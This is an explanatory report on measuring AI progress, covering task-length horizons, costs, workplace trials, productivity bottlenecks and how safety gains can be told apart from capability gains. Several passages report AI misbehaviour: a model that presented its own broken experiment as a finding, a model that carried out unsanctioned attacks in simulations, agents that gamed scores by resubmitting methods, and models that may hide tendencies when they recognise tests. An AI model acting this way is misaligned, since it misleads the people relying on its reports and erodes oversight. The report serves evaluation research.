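| April 2025 | o3 | 110 minutes | Original 170 |
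| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original 170 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original 170 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | Enlarged to 228 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this rate more than their estimate of any single model's horizon. If the tasks are too easy, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, but the rate of growth stays the same.

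"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also includes a comparison of failed attempts by older and newer models. In 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from 2023, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later reasoning model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, although it gave up too early in half of the 32. Better recovery from mistakes is a large part of why models can finish longer tasks, and single-question tests hardly measure it.

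### Running out of tasks

Estimates of how long a task the best models could finish became less precise as the models improved. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, it ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Estimating the task length at which an agent fails half the time requires many tasks that it fails. Once an agent succeeds at nearly everything, a few very long tasks determine where the fitted success curve crosses 50%. METR estimates the uncertainty by refitting the curve to thousands of random samples of its tasks. If a sample leaves out a few of the remaining failures, the estimated length rises sharply.

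Long tasks were scarce from the start. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were competing. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated too.

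Small decisions in the analysis then began to matter more. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, just as Claude Mythos Preview reached about that level. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement this caused online.

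Adding longer tasks is an obvious remedy, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined.

### The November 2026 update

METR reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

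A rough check supports the faster pace. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 means the horizon doubled about every 4.2 months, whereas the old rate would have produced a horizon of just under 8 hours. The weakest part of this evidence is the length assigned to the longest tasks. According to Kwa's note, Tom Cunningham, also of METR, warned that most of the longer tasks in the earlier sets had no recorded human completion times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration. If the newest models' horizon were half as long as reported, the same check would give a doubling time of 5.3 months, still faster than before 2025.

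If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month, or 167 hours, in about September 2027. The original paper's central estimate was mid-2029. What a horizon that long would mean is unclear, because METR's earlier tasks were all self-contained and involved no discussion with a person, while people who work on something for months usually have colleagues and a manager. Kwa points out that without tasks that involve other people, nobody can say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could run a three-year project alone or would need the feedback an employee gets.

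The update also covers work that software cannot grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the outcome.

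Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The count of useful evaluations stays at zero until a model produces one that somebody wants, so models could have been improving steadily without changing it. These tasks are also close to the core of AI research, where much of the job is choosing what to test. A 27-hour horizon on programming tasks is weak evidence that a model could make those choices.

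### The tasks, the testers and the 50% bar

Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unlike real work, and METR largely agrees. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This answers the objection to the trend, but only for tasks that are marked automatically, because even the messier ones were.

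Automatic marking probably overstates what the models can do. Any task that a program can mark can also be used for training, so testers who want results that carry over to real work have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which Kwa admits is hard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed only an estimated 46% of the research tasks that its staff gave them in October, and those tasks were two to four hours long, far short of 27 hours.

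Critics also often point out that the human testers, though skilled, were new to each task. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, work that takes a contractor 27 hours would take someone who knew the project between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. METR accepts this criticism and recommends treating its times as those of a new hire or a freelancer.

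METR's time horizons are also biased in the opposite direction, because METR ignored attempts in which a tester gave up or failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included these attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Allowing for differences between testers could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

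The graph could still understate how fast horizons have been growing. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best testers, the long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Another objection is that a 50% success rate is too low for work such as accounting. Kwa says that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. METR defends the 50% threshold partly because it gives the most precise estimate from a limited set of tasks. The trend is also nearly identical at 80%. In the original study, the doubling time was 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%.

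A 50% success rate can be valuable when failures are easy to spot. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. Suppose a person would charge $1,000 for a task. Trying an agent first costs $30, and half the time you still have to pay the person $1,000, so the average cost is $530. The saving disappears if checking the agent's work costs $470 or more. So the same horizon can be very useful to a programmer with good automatic tests but nearly worthless to someone who has to reread every line.

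### How horizons differ between kinds of work

METR's headline figures apply to software and closely related research. When it used the same method in other domains, it found horizons of similar length in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, which is too short for the Wozniak test.

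These measurements date from January 2026 or earlier, and computer use has improved since. METR also found exponential growth at similar rates in other domains. If computer use keeps pace with software, a 40- to 100-fold gap amounts to between a year and a half and two years of progress at the latest rate.

Horizons can differ almost as much within software. On a benchmark called MirrorCode, agents have to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its code. By June 2026 they could recreate programs that would take people weeks, according to a progress report by METR (2026), while horizons on the ordinary software tasks were about 16 hours. The original program fully defines what the copy should do, so the agent never has to guess what anyone wants.

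Some sets of tasks may not have a horizon. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of real freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a fair guide to the hours a job takes, and if success doesn't decline as jobs get longer, there is no curve to fit to estimate a horizon. Kwa does not know why the decline is missing on SWE-Lancer.

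### From time to cost

The time horizon also doesn't measure what the agent's work costs. A developer could lengthen the horizon by letting the agent run longer and spend more, until it costs more than the person it was meant to replace. Redwood Research argues that this has not been happening. It says bills have risen because models now finish longer tasks, while their cost has stayed at about 3% of the cost of human labour.

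In July 2026 METR introduced the expenditure horizon, which replaces hours with money. According to The Decoder, it marks the point at which an agent becomes more expensive than a person. This suits open-ended work better than pass-or-fail scoring does, because more spending on such work buys a better result.

Suppose an agent and an engineer are both trying to speed up a slow program. The agent makes it four times faster for $200, but spending more on the agent brings no further improvement. The engineer is slower to start, reaches the same speed after $800 of paid time, and keeps improving it. The agent is the better buy only for budgets below $800, so its expenditure horizon on this task is $800.

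Real agents seem to behave roughly like the one in the example. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, found that they can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. The returns to spending more therefore diminish faster for agents than for people. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem may be an exception, because it used so many agents, but nobody outside the company knows how far a smaller effort would have got.

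The July results were soon out of date because they do not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 matches its predecessor's performance with 26% fewer computing steps on average, and doubles the predecessor's score on a test called Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task. The higher score probably matters more to the expenditure horizon than the reduction in steps. If the agent in the example became 26% cheaper but got stuck just as quickly, the engineer would still overtake it at $800.

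## Do gains on tests carry over into real work?

Researchers measure time horizons and expenditure horizons on tasks they set up as tests. Most people care more about how well a system would do their own work, which can be quite different from these tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice.

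Tests often overstate AI's abilities, partly because their tasks are easy to grade and developers may train for them. Another reason is that benchmark designers usually want to distinguish new models from old ones rather than from people, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on agents doing real work. They cover research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to coding agents, so nobody designed them as a test. The company estimated how long each task would take a person and how often agents succeeded on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

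Some delegated work has no clear outcome, which makes any success rate uncertain. The Rundown AI notes that the charts in OpenAI's September report left such tasks out. If agents finish 40 of 100 tasks, fail 40 and leave 20 unclear, dropping the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

Requiring agents to work alone is also a strict standard. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. A manager who doesn't mind answering one question in an afternoon would probably count those as successes, which would more than double the success rate.

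The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific jobs, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
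|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

The bottom row is programming, where models do extremely well on benchmarks. Task length may explain part of the spread, since checking on a training run could take much less time than changing a serving system. Even so, someone who knew only the coding benchmarks would probably not have guessed this order.

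The differences also make the rise over time harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. That effect could be large. If staff gave agents only serving-code tasks, the success rate would be 25%. If 39% of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the rate would be 46% without any improvement in the agents.

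The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people who see an agent succeed may try it on something harder. The mix of tasks has very likely changed, since the agents' working time grew elevenfold from May, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The doubling from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI, but weaker evidence of how much more capable they became.

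### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of a changing mix of tasks by choosing the tasks itself. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

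In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%, but Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would still have needed to be rejected or revised if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, and someone who trusted the rest of its report might have published the mistake.

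Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a new round in November met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor at checking one another's work.

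GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in that round, 17 points below Fable 5.2. But the two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

One likely reason is that the index uses benchmarks with well-defined questions, while much of Epoch AI's work requires guessing what a colleague wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user asked for. He also says it is good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which would not help when people grade the work by hand. This is a reviewer's judgement rather than an experiment, but it fits the pattern of scores.

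Another reason may be the choice of tasks. In a set of 11, failing two completely lowers the score by 18 points, so a few tasks that happen to suit one model could produce much of the gap. The order can also reverse on different work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, although they call it bad at software engineering. Epoch AI's result is therefore good evidence about which model Epoch AI should use, but much weaker evidence about which is better at work in general.

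The finding that no model passed any task may partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. Epoch AI had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once models can do it, models will keep failing all the remaining tasks even as they improve.

Models have done similarly poorly on other tests of office work. AA-Briefcase gives them projects that would take people weeks, with thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and data files to work from. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models missed whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from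 combining several sources. A busy client could easily miss those details too.

A low pass rate like this can hide a lot of progress. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. Raising the chance to 99% would lift the pass rate to 82%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a model could fail almost every task for years and then start passing suddenly.

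Old results are a poor guide to current systems. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent of October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects. That figure describes systems that are more than a year old, though commentators still cite it.

### Trials of developers with and without AI

A model that can't finish a job alone may still help a person finish it sooner. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* explains that each programmer listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose the ones on which the programmer could use AI. Most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

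In a 2025 trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far better. The misjudgement is more important now, because much of the evidence that AI is useful comes from asking its users. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae. They may well be right, but the trial is a reason not to estimate speedups from such answers.

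METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that its data were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. Suppose half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and the other half gain nothing. If everyone in the first half refuses, the trial will find that AI makes no difference.

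The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made tasks hard to time. If someone spends an hour supervising agents on three tasks, it isn't obvious whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data is "only very weak evidence" for how much.

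In a newer study design, nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

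The study measured a real gain in human work between two generations of model, rather than relying on estimates from memory. But it was a pilot with a single task that a computer can score, and models are strongest on tasks of that kind. It also compared one model with another, so it doesn't show how much either improves on working without AI.

### Ramez Naam's thirtyfold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work is enormous. He uses recent models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the length of task they should complete 80% of the time, then compares the estimates with records of tasks inside two AI companies. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

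Part of the gap comes from extrapolation. The 33-fold figure relies on a projected horizon of almost nine hours (33 times 16 minutes), but the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's agents fall short of that by a factor of 15. Newer models may well have longer horizons than Mythos Preview.

A bigger problem is that the two sets of task times may describe people with different levels of experience. METR times people who are new to each task, and in its one small comparison these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe someone who already knows its systems, adjusting for this difference shrinks the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam recognises the difference but puts it at tenfold at most, which would still leave a more than threefold gap.

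Unlike a METR task, a colleague's request may be vague or impossible, and the agent's tools may break. These problems matter most when the target success rate is high. If 15% of requests are hopeless for anyone, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are hopeless, it must complete all the others. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions. But how large the adjustment should be depends on how often requests are hopeless, which is hard to judge from outside the company.

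The choice of 80% also affects the result. One can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, but the results are rough because there are only two points for each month.

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
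| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the October figure is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR reports for the best public models. The difference between newcomers and maintainers could explain a gap that large on its own, but it probably isn't the only cause, because OpenAI's tasks are also messier.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. The bottom row of the table supports his argument. The top row is more encouraging, because a doubling every five months is not much slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. The agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Staff may also have begun giving them short tasks that were harder or less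 clear.

Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons overstate the length of tasks that agents can reliably finish at work. His multiple of 33 is much less certain, because it combines a real loss of performance on messy work with a projection, a difference in whose hours are counted, and a success rate that is especially sensitive to bad requests.

### How one slow step holds back the rest

Suppose every test were accurate and AI really did make most of a job much faster. The output could still grow surprisingly little. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

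overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, eight for writing code and two for reviewing it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the writing takes 48 minutes and the review still takes two hours. The whole job then takes 2.8 hours, which is only about 3.6 times faster, and review accounts for 71% of that time. A model that made the writing a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up only to 4.8 times. Keeping the tenfold gain in writing and halving the review time would raise it to 5.6 times.

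Data from software companies show this pattern. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests (proposed changes for others to review) by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The increase in lines of code exaggerates the initial gain, because a longer program is not necessarily better. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model increased the code its staff merged eightfold, but METR (2026) notes that this figure is difficult to convert into research productivity.

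Review, the slow step, can also get slower. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, they compared changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not. Coding became more productive, but without a matching rise in output. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. If the two hours of review in the example grew to three, the overall speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.6.

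The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same order, but they may not. By mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, so they could review one piece of work while agents produced others. When code is easier to produce, people may also attempt projects they would once have skipped, and some of those will never lead to a software release.

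The need for human judgment and computing power can slow AI research. OpenAI says people remain central to its research, and its staff think they are still better than agents at choosing which ideas to pursue. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but eWeek points out that the supply of computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

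In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how their researchers divide their time and how often AI errors get past human review. A record of researchers' time would help identify the step that is holding up the rest and give some warning of a jump in output. In the ten-hour job, making the writing ten times faster speeds up the whole job by 3.6 times, and making review ten times faster as well would raise the overall speedup to ten times. Modest gains in output so far are therefore poor evidence that later gains will be modest too.

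## How can progress in safety be told apart from progress in capability?

Benchmarks, time horizons and workplace trials all measure what AI systems can do. Measuring whether they are becoming safer is harder, partly because a more capable model often does better on safety tests even if nobody has tried to make it safer. A test of truthfulness, for example, may mainly measure how many facts a model knows.

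*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. Companies may do this to look responsible, but it can also happen out of habit, because people tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

### Which safety tests track capability

Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score. To calculate it, they used principal component analysis to extract the main factor behind the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This factor accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.

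The researchers then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They counted correlations below 40% as low.

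| What the safety test looks for | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Conversation that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
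| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the answer the user prefers | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what most people consider wrong, which is a kind of knowledge. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model behaves, and more capable models tended to do worse on both.

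Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because tests that sound alike can give opposite results. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions where the text doesn't contain enough information to answer and others where it does. The correlation between scores and capability was −37.3% for the first kind and 76.8% for the second, which is closer to a reading test. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second kind as a measure of safety.

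Even the scoring formula can make the difference. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Many researchers measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score has two parts:

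Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident but right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.09 because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, accuracy on a general-knowledge test had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score and 20.1% with calibration error alone.

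### Faults that capability may fix anyway

A safety property can matter a great deal even if it improves with capability. A model that invents fewer drug interactions is safer for patients, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they think safety researchers should focus on faults that will remain as models grow. They also say that developers shouldn't claim progress in safety unless safety has improved relative to capability.

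This advice is less convincing when the fix will come late, because a fault that will disappear in three years can still hurt people who use today's models. A high correlation with capability may also mean that a benchmark misses the part of the problem that matters. Ren and colleagues make this point about tests of human preference. If dangerous edge cases will persist in more capable models, as many alignment researchers expect, these tests are not measuring them.

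The exact correlations are also a poor guide to current models. The 26 models date from 2024 or earlier and range from tiny to fairly large. Such a wide range exaggerates correlations, including those between ordinary benchmarks. Developers gave the models different amounts of safety training, so the figures can't show what would happen if one developer made its model more capable and changed nothing else.

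The 2026 evidence covers individual models rather than dozens at once, but it supports the warning that results depend heavily on the test. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September as its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows what people intend. The model never went beyond its permitted target on OpenAI's own hacking test.

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both tests measure whether a model stays within its permissions, but a model can learn restraint in one situation without applying it in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

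### Averages and worst cases

An average is often a reasonable summary of capability, but it is less useful for safety, because a few rare failures can do most of the harm and the number of failures depends on how much people use a system. Suppose an AI assistant does a million tasks a month and fails dangerously in 1% of them, or 10,000 times. The next version fails dangerously in only 0.1% of tasks, but people now give it 20 million a month, so the public faces 20,000 dangerous failures, twice as many as before.

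The average is even less informative when someone is deliberately attacking the model. If a model resists 99 out of 100 known jailbreaks, its average is excellent, but anyone who finds the one that works can reuse it and share it. An attacker can also succeed just by trying many times. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

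In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Each of these jailbreaks works on many kinds of forbidden request. The share of attacks that a system blocks would be a poor measure of its safety against someone with such a tool. The time and skill needed to find a working attack would be a better measure of progress.

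The Institute's October 2026 study of open-weight protein models shows a similar gap between ordinary use and attack. The Institute found that removing dangerous material from the training data was effective and selective, but that the effect might not last if someone trains the model further. A test of the model as released could therefore show a real safety gain that a determined user can undo.

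Tests that find no failures can still miss rare ones. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is a 29% chance that 122 independent runs will all look clean. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs, and those runs would have to resemble the situations in which the model will be used.

A more capable model can also misbehave less often yet pose more risk, because each failure can do more harm. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one that posed its greatest alignment-related risk. Conversely, a model may be safe mainly because it can't do much. METR gave this as its main reason for agreeing in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

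### AI agents that reduce alignment failures

One way to separate safety from capability is to change a single model's training and measure both before and after. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and leaks of private information.

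Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up, and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, using this formula for each:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, so they could not succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, so the agents could not improve its safety scores by making it useless.

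The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly carried over to simulated conversations with an automated auditor, and to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the models' behaviour really changed, since they had not simply become larger or copied a stronger model.

The failures became less common but did not disappear. In two later comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The capability check could miss small losses, or damage to skills it did not cover, such as programming. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers routinely use to make models better agents.

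The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. But the researchers had up to eight hours to produce an idea and could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. The comparison mainly shows that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour each, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

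Monitors also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In an experiment closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Achieving most of the gain on these ten failures falls far short of matching all of the company's safety work, much of which may concern problems outside the audit.

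### Judging which safety research is worth doing

The automated researchers had a clear target because people had already chosen the failures and built the tests. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied the earlier step of deciding which research is worth doing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write safety research proposals. Experienced researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other and the raters were confident in their scores.

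Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. The uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was not clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents.

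Some of the poor performance may come from a single bias that might be fairly easy to correct. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in same-question pairs, models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question.

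TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only an estimated 53% of the time. Choosing only confident, clear-cut preferences made the test more reliable but removed the kind of dispute that safety researchers face most often. Even so, TASTE and the automated-researcher study suggest that AI can already speed up work on failures people know how to measure but remains a poor judge of what to work on next. If so, progress will be fastest on those failures, and a rising average across existing safety tests could hide a lack of progress on others.

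### When a model recognises a test

A safety test may also measure how a model behaves when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters more in safety tests than in mathematics tests, because a model can hide a bad tendency but cannot fake the ability to solve a hard problem.

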